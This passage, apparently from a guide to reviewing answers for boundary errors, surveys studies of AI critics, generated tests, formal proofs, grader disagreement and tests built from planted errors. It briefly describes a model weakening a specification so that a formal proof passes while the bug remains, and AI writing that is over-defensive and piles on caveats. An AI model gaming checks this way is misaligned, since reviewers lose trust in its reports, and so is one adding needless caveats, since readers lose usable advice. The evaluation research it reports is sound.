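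Even a detailed rubric can let a grader defend either of two scores for the same proof. In one problem, a sum is zero whenever n is even. The rubric assigns 0.75 to a proof that misses this fact but 0.5 to one whose result is correct only for odd n, and the same proof could fit both descriptions.

### Why graders disagree about "major" and "minor"

*When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared graders in a university course on economics and computing. Three graduate and three undergraduate teaching assistants shared the marking of 30 students' answers to a five-part proof problem, 150 parts in all. One graduate, one undergraduate and an AI grader marked each answer independently. On solution quality, the graduate and the undergraduate chose the same rubric level for 130 parts. The AI grader agreed with the graduate on 101 parts and with the undergraduate on 94.

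Disagreements between the assistants often arose because one of them had missed an error. When the AI grader disagreed with the assistants, it had often found a real mistake but marked it more harshly than they did, probably because, as Mahinpei and colleagues suggest, calling an error "major" or "minor" is partly subjective. In a sample rubric from the course, a proof with "minor (but non-trivial) issues" in its logic gets 6.5 points out of 8, while one that makes significant progress without fully solving the problem gets 5. The AI grader also took marks off for skipped steps that the course allowed students to skip.

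The gap was widest on the last part of the problem, where the graduate and the undergraduate agreed on the marks for 28 of the 30 answers, but the AI grader agreed with each of them on only 10. This was a single course, and the AI grader was o3-mini, now an old model, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the two causes of disagreement need different remedies, so reviewers who give different scores should first compare the errors they found. If one of them missed the counterexample, seeing it may end the dispute. If both saw it, they need to discuss who would encounter the case and what would happen to them.

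Medical severity ratings are no easier to agree on. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a clinician regraded 20 facts that AI models had labelled critical, supporting or peripheral. The labels matched for 14 facts and differed by one step for the other six. But the clinician kept only three of the AI models' seven critical labels.

Finer scales may make this worse. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how severe AI errors are, two AI judges used a nine-level scale, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.285 out of 1.

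A high agreement rate can also hide disagreement about severity. The physicians who rated actions for NOHARM had an agreement rate of 95.5% on a nine-point scale, but ratings up to two points apart counted as agreement. A rating of 7 means leaving out the action would cause mild harm, 8 means moderate harm and 9 means severe harm. So three physicians who rated an action 7, 8 and 9 would count as agreeing because they all think the patient needs it, even though they disagree about how much harm leaving it out would cause.

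#### Using a third reviewer

*QEDBENCH* assigned each problem to two independent experts whenever possible, and a third settled any disagreement. Wu and colleagues instead used a fixed rule that lowers an error by one level unless all three physicians call it severe. An error with two votes for "severe" and one for "moderate" therefore counts as moderate, with a weight of 8 instead of 24.

That rule stops one alarmed physician from getting an error rated severe, but it also lets one lenient physician block that rating. This is reasonable for ranking AI models, where a few noisy ratings could distort the results, but riskier for deciding whether patients should see an answer. A third reviewer who reads both arguments can also discover that one side has the facts wrong, which combining scores cannot reveal.

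### Writing the verdict

A useful verdict gives the case, the wrong result, the right result, and the smallest change that makes the answer true. It can be short. When Naziri and colleagues reported a bug in SUBSTITUTE, a function in the ArangoDB database that replaces every occurrence of one piece of text with another, they needed only a one-line query, the result it gave, and the result it should have given. The developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day.

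| Case | What the answer gives | Right result | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSTITUTE on an empty text | No value, and a warning | An empty text | Return an empty text unchanged |
| Metformin for a patient with an eGFR of 44 | Start the drug | Don't start it | Add "if eGFR is above 45" |
| The dual of the dual of two separate triangles | The original graph, with 6 vertices | A graph with 5 vertices | Change "a plane graph" to "a connected plane graph" |

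The change should cover every case where the answer is wrong and no others. This is why the metformin correction uses 45 instead of 30 and doesn't rule out everyone with kidney disease.

Sometimes the smallest change that corrects an answer is to narrow its claim. For example, the rule that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year is correct if limited to 1901 to 2099, and that limit is fine if the person asking doesn't need any other years.

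The verdict should also include how serious the error is and why, so that another reviewer can agree or disagree with the reasoning. For example, "Severe: the build-up of lactic acid can be fatal, and a patient wouldn't know to ask about it" is more useful than "Major error", which gives no reason.

### When reviewers ask for too many caveats

A reviewer who has found several boundary errors may start demanding a caveat for every case they can imagine. This can produce an answer in which every sentence is true but the reader can't find the advice. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) lists several forms of this fault, including doubts without evidence, limits stated more than once, firm conclusions weakened with "may" or "appears to", and answers to objections that nobody raised.

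Criteria written by experts can be stricter than the question requires. Dixit and Hosseini had five AI judges examine the 1,135 physician-written criteria of a medical benchmark. For 55.9% of the criteria, a majority of the judges flagged the criterion as misaligned or too rigid, a category that includes excessive strictness. This figure is rough because the judges often disagreed about which criteria were at fault, and no physician checked their decisions.

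Teaching assistants in the study by Mahinpei and colleagues had a similar complaint. They often found the AI grader's feedback useful when a proof had major errors, but too long when the proof was largely correct. One rejected a suggestion to add more explanation because the steps were already "pretty clear".

Caveats may also stop working if readers see them too often. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers, suggests that people may stop noticing a standard warning repeated across many answers. They may also take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, and so trust the answer more.

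Even a true caveat takes time to read. If 10,000 people each spend five seconds on it, that is almost 14 hours in total. The caveat isn't worth including if it only saves ten of them an hour each, but it is if it keeps even one of them out of hospital.

Before asking for a caveat, a reviewer should be able to name a case within the scope and say what the reader should do differently. For example, "Test kidney function first, and start metformin only if eGFR is above 45" meets that standard, but "Metformin may not be suitable for everyone" doesn't.

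## What AI critics and automatic checks add, and how they mislead

AI critics, generated tests and formal proofs can each help a reviewer find boundary errors, but each leaves a different part of the work to the reviewer.

| Tool | What it takes over | What it leaves to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic | Reading the whole answer, and any code or sources, for possible errors | Deciding which reported errors are real, and finding the ones the critic missed |
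| Generated tests | Running many cases, and running them again after every change | Choosing the boundaries and knowing the right results |
| Formal proof | Covering every input within a specification | Checking that the specification covers what the question asked |

Most of the studies below count errors of every kind, so their figures are only a rough guide to boundary errors.

### Flawed proofs that critics pass

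*QEDBENCH* measures how often AI critics accept bad proofs. Five AI models attempted 272 problems from ten areas of university mathematics. Forty-eight experts with PhD-level training spent more than 1,000 hours marking the proofs, and seven AI critics marked the same ones.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient critic, passed 90.2%, including about three quarters of those the experts had failed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest critic, passed 38% of the proofs the experts had failed.

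Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 proofs like these, about 323 of them flawed, and reads only the ones GPT-5.2 Pro rejects. The critic rejects 259 proofs, of which 200 are flawed, and passes the other 741. The reviewer reads only about a quarter of the proofs but misses 123 flawed ones. That means about one in six of the proofs the critic passed are flawed.

A critic's overall pass rate can hide its mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of the seven to the experts' 67.7%. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones, so it misjudged roughly one proof in five.

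The critics scored too high most of all in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because they took marks off when a proof skipped routine steps that specialists leave out.

The comments on the plane-graph proofs show how a critic can miss a boundary error. The task was to prove that every connected plane graph has a dual, but the proofs never used connectedness. Claude Opus 4.5 gave one of them 0.9, while an expert gave it 0.5. The model mainly objected that the argument about edges not crossing was too informal. It also noted that the proof asserted without proof that the faces of the dual match the vertices of the original graph. That match fails when the graph is in two pieces, but the model didn't link the unproved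 step to the missing condition.

A reviewer can look for this kind of gap by checking where a proof uses each condition of the theorem. If the proof never uses a condition, either the theorem is true without it or the proof is wrong.

An AI critic's comments are more useful than its scores, because it sometimes identifies a serious error and still gives a decent score. In an analysis problem, GPT-5.2 Pro explained why the function in the proof did not have the required property, then gave the proof 0.5. It also gave 0.5 to a file that contained only the problem and an error message, for "including the correct problem context and formatting".

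Critics can also go wrong when the question contains a false claim. In one case, the task was to prove an "if and only if" statement that is true in only one direction. DeepSeek-V3 accepted one answer's counterexample as valid, but deducted a quarter of the marks because the task was to give a proof.

### What critics add to human reviewers

AI critics also find things that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers, most from *Nature Communications*. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by sufficient evidence.

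Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% met all three standards, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. The AI critics could make at most five criticisms per paper, which probably helped, since the human reviewers also listed minor points. But the AI critics also did work that people tend to skip. For example, they opened the papers' code, which one scientist admitted to not doing regularly because it takes too long.

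About a quarter of the points the AI critics raised appeared in no human review, and 82% of those were correct. However, three AI critics together made only 46% of the points that human reviewers had made, so a reviewer who left the whole job to several critics would miss many of those points.

The critics also tended to repeat one another. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviews of the same paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI critics made the same point, compared with 3% of pairs from two people. Part of this gap arose because the AI critics made fewer points, averaging about four per review while the human reviewers averaged about nine.

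An AI critic helps more when it misses different errors from the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of flawed answers and a critic catches 62%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.40 × 0.38, or 15%, so together they catch 85%. If the critic catches every flawed answer the reviewer catches, together they catch only 62%. A second AI critic will usually add less than a second person with a similar catch rate, because its misses overlap more with the first critic's.

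### False alarms, and what silence means

In Kim and colleagues' study, between 82% and 86% of the AI critics' points were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewers and 79% for the worst. The scientists complained most often that the critics lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. A specialist replied that the researchers keep this information inside CERN, the laboratory where they did the work, and that nobody expects them to publish it.

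Another common false alarm, especially relevant to edge cases, is a critic calling something missing when it is in the paper. Scientists pointed this out in 37 comments. For instance, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper had an equation and several lines of text that corrected for it.

False alarms take time to check, and people stop using a tool that produces too many. This is why OpenAI designed its AI code reviewer to miss some real problems in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will bypass a slow or noisy checker, which then gives no protection.

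By October 2025 the tool was checking more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. This suggests that many of the comments were worth reading, but it doesn't measure how many were right, since people can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one.

The design also limits what a reviewer can conclude when the tool makes no comment. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent wrote entirely by itself. The other 64% may have been fine or may have contained errors that the tool wasn't confident enough to report. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

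Users can shift the balance by asking for only the most critical problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. The broadest request suits someone who is hunting for boundary errors and has time to check the results, but not a busy programmer who only wants to avoid disasters.

### Getting more out of a critic

A critic does better when it has something to compare the answer with. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this while developing an AI critic called ProofGrader. Experts marked 435 AI-written proofs of 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. Six models then marked the proofs with different kinds of help. The table gives the average distance from the experts' marks, in points, for three of the models.

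| Help given to the critic | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.71 | 2.11 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.91 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| Both | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.34 |

A reference solution shows which steps a complete proof needs, so the critic can check for missing ones. Without a reference solution, the critic has only the proof, which doesn't show that a step is missing. A marking scheme helps more because it lists the steps and gives each one a value.

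One of the competition problems shows how a marking scheme can help a critic catch a hidden condition. The problem concerns a polynomial with no repeated roots, and its reference solution includes the equations r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0, where r₁ and r₂ come from different roots. Subtracting them gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, so b must be zero, but only because r₁ and r₂ are different. The marking scheme takes off a point if a proof doesn't use that fact, but to a critic without the scheme, the algebra looks fine.

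All six models marked proofs more accurately with a reference solution than with no help, and even more accurately with a marking scheme. Only o3 did better with both documents than with the scheme alone. The documents also reduced leniency. On average, o3's marks were 0.92 points too high with no help and almost exactly right with both documents.

An AI model wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable. Because the rest may be flawed, a reviewer should read a generated scheme before relying on it. If the scheme leaves out a boundary case, the critic will probably miss it too.

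Asking a critic to be stricter seems to help less. When *QEDBENCH* gave GPT-5.2 Pro a rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without proof, the model still passed 34.4% of the flawed proofs, down from 38%.

Better access to the material helps more. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines.

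A critic may also leave out useful points if the limit on comments is low. Kim and colleagues turned their study into a benchmark in which AI agents replace the scientists as judges. With a limit of five criticisms per paper, GPT-5.4 found 27% of the human reviewers' best points. With a limit of fifteen, it found 42%, and about 95% of its criticisms still met all three standards. The older GPT-5.2 found 32% with a limit of five, so a newer critic doesn't necessarily report more of these points.

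### Generated tests

AI models can write tests for code in addition to commenting on it. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests on 29 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A test counted as catching a bug if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired version. Tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of the bugs, and the projects' own human-written tests caught five.

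The comparison was uneven because the model had received a description of each bug and the change that repaired it, while people had written their tests without knowing about the bug. Vathana and colleagues report that the model's advantage disappears without this information. Their result shows that once somebody has found a boundary error, a model can often write a test that will catch the same error if it returns.

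Even when given the repair, the model wrote tests that missed nine of the 29 bugs. A reviewer who asks for a test should therefore first check that it fails on the faulty version.

The study also shows that coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, can mislead. Across all 52 tasks in the study, the human tests covered 84.8% of lines and the AI tests 88.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet the AI tests caught four times as many of the 29 bugs. In the courier program, tests in the middle of each weight group can likewise run every line and still miss the error at exactly 2,000 grams.

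When code is new, nobody can describe its bugs yet, but the reviewer can still ask for tests of specific boundaries, such as page 0 and page −1. A general request for edge cases is less effective, as Haeri and Ghelichi found with drafts from Claude Opus 4.8.

The reviewer should also supply the correct results for the tests, because a model that writes tests by reading the code may just record what the code does. A test that expects split_money to return an empty list for zero people will pass even though the ten cents are still missing.

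### Formal proofs and their specifications

Tests cover only the cases somebody runs, while a formal proof covers every input within the program's specification, which states precisely what the program should do. Software can check each step of the proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to look for mistakes in it but still has to read the specification.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write some of these proofs.

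Suppose a model proves that a program can't crash from a memory error, for every input up to a certain size, as long as the program runs in a single thread. No practical number of tests could establish that. But the guarantee doesn't cover larger inputs or programs with several threads, and a program can give a wrong result without any memory error.

The split_money function shows how a boundary error can survive a valid proof. Suppose the specification requires the function to return n parts that add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. This can't be proved for every n, because zero parts can't add up to ten cents, and the failed attempt exposes the boundary. A model could then add the condition "n is at least 1" to the specification. The proof would succeed and the checking software would accept it, but the function would still lose the money when n is zero. The condition is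 reasonable only if something else in the program prevents n from being zero, and the reviewer has to check that.

A specification can also be too weak. If it only requires a sorting function to return its output in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

Formal proofs in mathematics have the same weakness. *QEDBENCH* considered them as a replacement for expert marking but rejected them, partly because a model can produce a valid formal proof of a weaker or different statement. An expert would still have had to spot the mismatch.

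### How people use AI advice

A critic's catch rate doesn't determine how well a person does with its help, because people can accept bad advice or ignore good advice. Two medical experiments found both problems, though the doctors in them used AI advice to answer clinical questions, which isn't quite the same as reviewing an answer.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions. They answered each question alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, the physicians corrected 110 wrong ones, left 105 wrong, and changed 23 from right to wrong.

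That is nearly five corrections for every right answer lost, but the physicians could have gained more. The assistant was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which three physicians had rated its sources, so it probably did better alone than the physicians did with its help.

The sources seem to have mattered a great deal when the physician was right and the assistant was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the assistant's answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their right answer in only 8 of 23. But the physicians rated the sources themselves, and someone already persuaded by an answer may read its sources more generously, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

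Boundary errors make this problem worse because, as with the simple leap-year rule, a real source can support the core of a wrong answer.

In the second experiment, which was part of the NOHARM project, physicians underused AI advice. Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians each write treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better when AI was available, but they still scored lower than those of the leading models alone. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 often left out valuable recommendations it had given them.

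Wu and colleagues found that adding those recommendations would have made the plans better than either the physicians' own or the AI's. This is a best case because it adds only advice that specialists had already rated as appropriate, and physicians at work don't have those ratings. Still, telling people to trust AI less would have been bad advice in this study, even though it might have preserved some of the 23 right answers in the dermatology study.

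### Working rules

The main reason to judge an answer before consulting a critic is to keep the two judgements independent. In the earlier example, a reviewer and a critic who miss different errors catch 85% of flawed answers between them. If the reviewer reads the critic's verdict first and adopts it, they catch only the critic's 62%. Reviewers who write down their own verdict first are also less likely to drop a sound objection without noticing.

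This rule and several others follow from the evidence above, but researchers have tested only some of them.

| Rule | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Judge first and consult the critic second | Not against another order. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all worked this way and improved, but still lost 23 right answers |
| Give the critic a marking scheme, or at least a reference solution | Yes. All six of Ma and colleagues' models marked more accurately |
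| Let the critic see the whole project and run the code | Yes, by Trębacz and colleagues with GPT-5 |
| Allow the critic plenty of comments | Yes, by Kim and colleagues with GPT-5.4, though AI agents judged the results |
| If a critic calls something missing, search the answer for it | No |
| Open each source and check that it covers the case in question | No |
| Accept or reject each of the critic's suggestions separately | No |

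The untested rules take little effort to follow, and each is meant to prevent a mistake that people or critics made in these studies. For instance, the NOHARM physicians might have done better if they had gone through suggestions one at a time, but they might also have accepted more bad advice.

If the reviewer and the critic disagree, a specific case is more useful than another opinion. The reviewer can ask the critic for an input on which the answer fails, then run it or work out the right result by hand. Any repair the critic suggests needs its own test, since a critic can be right about the error and wrong about the repair, as with the file path check that still followed links out of the directory. A counterexample the reviewer has confirmed is valid whether or not the critic agrees. For example, the double dual of two separate triangles has five vertices, even if all seven critics pass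 a proof that it has six.

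## How to test a reviewer

A reviewer who misses a boundary error rarely hears about it, so ordinary work doesn't show how many errors get past them. A tester can measure this by planting boundary errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The medical journal *BMJ* tested its peer reviewers this way in a trial of reviewer training, and researchers now use the same method to test AI critics.

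### Building the test

1. Collect answers that experts have verified, in the field the reviewer works in.
2. Plant one boundary error in each of some of them. Write down its kind, its severity and a counterexample.
3. Ask a second expert to confirm that each counterexample lies within the scope, and to rate the severity without seeing the first rating.
4. Leave the other answers untouched.
5. Shuffle them all together, and don't tell the reviewer which answers contain errors or how many do.
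6. Ask the reviewer for a verdict on each answer, with a reason and a failing case.
7. Count catches among the planted errors and false alarms among the untouched answers, and keep the two numbers apart.

Planting a boundary error is usually easy, because the tester only has to delete a condition or move a threshold:

| Verified answer | With a planted error | Kind | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Test kidney function, and start metformin only if eGFR is above 45." | "Start metformin." | Omitted condition | Severe |
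| The same | "Test kidney function, and start metformin only if eGFR is above 30." | Threshold in the wrong place | Moderate |
| "The dual of the dual of a connected plane graph is the original graph." | The same without "connected" | Dropped hypothesis | Moderate |
| "Parcels up to and including 2 kg cost £3." | "Parcels under 2 kg cost £3." | Boundary value on the wrong side | Mild |

No reviewer should see both metformin versions, because comparing them gives the error away.

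Finding answers that are really correct is harder than it looks. McAleese and colleagues ran an AI critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the report. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critic's report, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a collection of correct and flawed solutions with errors marked by experts, began with 319 solutions to medical exam questions, but the experts considered only 222 of them reliable enough to use.

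If an "untouched" answer contains a real error, a reviewer's correct objection could be counted as a false alarm. Someone therefore has to check every objection to an untouched answer before counting it as one. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of mistakes in published AI papers, reports separate measurements of an AI checker's catch rate and its false alarms. The researchers measured the catch rate using 90 mistakes they had planted in copies of papers. To measure false alarms, they had human annotators decide whether each of 316 flags pointed to a real mistake.

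Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. These scores are hard to compare because the study didn't measure false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues found that AI critics that invented more bugs also caught more of the planted ones.

Seven of Litvak's errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. So a test that contains only false statements will probably make a reviewer look better at finding boundary errors than they are.

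Recording the severity of each error also helps, because a single catch rate doesn't distinguish a reviewer who misses only subtle errors from one who misses everything. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught under 5% of even the blatant ones.

An edit can also leave traces that give the error away. If the tester deletes a condition but leaves an "otherwise" in the next sentence, a reviewer can spot the gap without knowing anything about the subject. The tester can check for this by asking a colleague from another field to pick out the edited answers. If the colleague does much better than guessing, the edits need more work.

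### Planted errors and natural ones

The 2024 CriticGPT study is an early example of planting errors in AI answers on a large scale. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. McAleese and colleagues also gave them access to an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed the bug at least once in three tries. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the research team.

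McAleese and colleagues then compared these planted bugs with natural ones that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's code. The planted bugs were harder to find and more severe on average. This doesn't prove that planted bugs are harder to find in general, because the natural set left out bugs that nobody had noticed, and those could be harder still.

Other contractors reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons. The most important is that the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked knowledge of the field, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

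A tester can often tell which reason applies by looking at what a reviewer missed. Someone who misses bugs only in code that uses one library probably doesn't know that library. If every reviewer misses an error, it may be very hard to spot, or the tester may be wrong to call it an error.

### How bad each planted error is

A planted error needs a severity rating, and experts don't always agree on one. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this disagreement for Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 proofs for testing AI critics. They began with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each proof, they picked a random target grade from 0 to 7, then planted errors that would lower the grade to that target under the marking scheme.

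The errors include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 slips in calculation and 6 incomplete justifications. A theorem applied where its conditions don't hold can be a boundary error, and so can a justification that leaves out a condition. Most of the other errors probably aren't boundary errors.

Two experts graded the proofs, and their agreement was 0.76 on a measure called quadratic weighted kappa. It is

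1 − (actual disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance),

where each disagreement counts as the square of the gap between the two grades. To get the chance figure, we pair every grade from one expert with every grade from the other and take the average.

Suppose one expert gives four proofs 7, 7, 2 and 0, and a second expert gives them 7, 3, 2 and 0. They differ only on the second proof, by 4 points, so the average squared gap is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If each of the first expert's scores is paired with each of the second's, the average squared gap over all 16 pairs is 17, so kappa is 1 − 4/17, or 0.76. If the second expert had given that proof a 6 instead of a 3, kappa would have been 0.99. A large disagreement therefore lowers kappa much more than a small one.

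The Trojan-Bench experts agreed on the grade for 58% of the proofs and came within one point of each other on 85%. They were at least two points apart on the rest, about seven proofs. A tester shouldn't penalise a reviewer for rating an error slightly differently from the key.

AI models can plant errors too. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 flawed proofs, and experts graded a sample of 50. About 83% of the experts' grades were within one point of the target grade. That is accurate enough to draft a test, but an expert still has to check each proof.

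### What counts as a catch

A reviewer who rejects the metformin answer because its tone is too casual hasn't caught the missing kidney test. Recchia and colleagues therefore score a reviewer's verdict separately from the reason given for it. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. On the medical questions, a clinician identified the right error in only 34% of the flawed solutions, while the best AI model did so in 80%.

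The hardest items were explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the real fault in 40% of these, and human programmers in 26%. A correct conclusion seems to make people and models less likely to notice bad reasoning. This would make boundary errors harder to find, since the core of the answer is right.

Somebody has to decide whether the reviewer's objection matches the planted error. This is easiest if the reviewer supplies a failing case, because the tester can run it or look it up. An AI model can compare written objections with the answer key, as Recchia and colleagues had Claude do. But AI judges often score too generously, so the tester should check a sample by hand.

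### Putting catches and false alarms together

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports both rates for human reviewers. EduPanel is an AI judge that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The planted errors were wrong ratings of these videos, not boundary errors, but the design is a good model for testing reviewers.

Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos, then saw the AI's ratings and reasons and recorded how far they agreed. Dong and colleagues had changed some of the AI's ratings by at least two points, and they compared the reviewers' responses to 26 altered ratings with their responses to 80 roughly correct ones. The reviewers knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors.

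| Size of the planted error | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% |
| 3 points | 41% |
| 4 points | 55% |
| All | 44% |

The false-alarm rate was 10%. Reviewers would probably do worse on boundary errors, because Dong and colleagues left out planted errors that required knowledge from outside the video. One video had an unplanted error of that sort. Its narration put DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 reviewers accepted the explanation when they first rated it. One commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge.

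#### Sensitivity and strictness

A reviewer who flags more answers usually catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. To compare a strict reviewer with a lenient one, we need a measure of how well each tells wrong answers from right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, provides one called d′ ("d-prime").

Suppose each answer gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, and the reviewer flags the answer if that level passes a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve for correct answers, and one of the same width but centred higher for wrong answers. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′.

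In the EduPanel test, reviewers flagged 10% of the correct ratings, so their threshold was 1.28 standard deviations above the centre for correct ratings. They flagged 44% of the wrong ones, so it was 0.15 above the centre for wrong ratings. The centres are therefore 1.28 − 0.15 = 1.13 apart. In symbols,

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13,

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0, whatever share of answers they flag. A d′ of 1.13 is clearly better than guessing, but the two curves still overlap a lot.

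Reviewers with the same d′ can have very different catch rates:

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate when d′ is 1.13 |
|---|---|
| 2% | 18% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 30% | 73% |

So a reviewer who catches 73% of errors isn't necessarily more skilled than one who catches 18%. They may just flag more.

The bell curves are an assumption, but they fit this case fairly well. Under that assumption, reviewers should agree less with a random planted error than with a random correct rating 79% of the time. Dong and colleagues measured 77%. The formula breaks down if a reviewer catches every planted error, because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21.

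#### How many flags are right

Neither d′ nor the catch rate gives the chance that a flagged answer is actually wrong. That also depends on how many of the answers are wrong to begin with. Suppose a reviewer with the EduPanel rates checks 1,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong answers | 44 | 56 |
| 900 right answers | 90 | 810 |

Of the 134 flags, only 44 are correct, or about 33%. Of the 866 answers that pass, 56 are wrong, so a pass reduces the chance of an error only from 10% to 6.5%.

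The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct depends partly on how many errors the tester chose to plant. In the EduPanel test, where about a quarter of the ratings were wrong, about 59% of the reviewers' flags were correct. If only 1% of the ratings had been wrong, the figure would have been about 4%.

### Why a test needs a baseline

Untouched answers also show how much of a reviewer's criticism comes from strictness or inconsistency. A March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much difference this can make.

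METR wanted to know whether AI-written bug fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for real projects. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five AI models. METR didn't tell them whether each patch came from AI or a person.

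METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their software. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

The other 32% weren't necessarily bad. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches on which maintainers differ. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks and were looking at old versions of the projects. If they reject about a third of patches that were good enough in reality, an AI patch they reject may be good enough too.

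METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. Even then, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. On average, the models' adjusted acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, and about a third of it would have come from the reviewers.

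Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept good patches with probability h and bad ones with probability f, and a share q of the patches is good, the acceptance rate is

A = qh + (1 − q)f, so q = (A − f) / (h − f).

With A = 34%, h = 68% and f = 0, q is 50%, as in METR's adjustment. But if maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, q falls to 24/58, or 41%. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bug reports, and they found an acceptable patch for only one of the reports. That suggests f is small for obvious failures. It could be larger for patches that pass the tests and fail only at a boundary, but METR would have had to plant some of these patches to measure it.

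#### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection, and many of the reasons concerned code quality, such as wordiness or not following the project's standards. But The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. So "half rejected" doesn't mean that half of these patches gave wrong results, and it isn't a rate of boundary errors.

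Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now well behind the best models.

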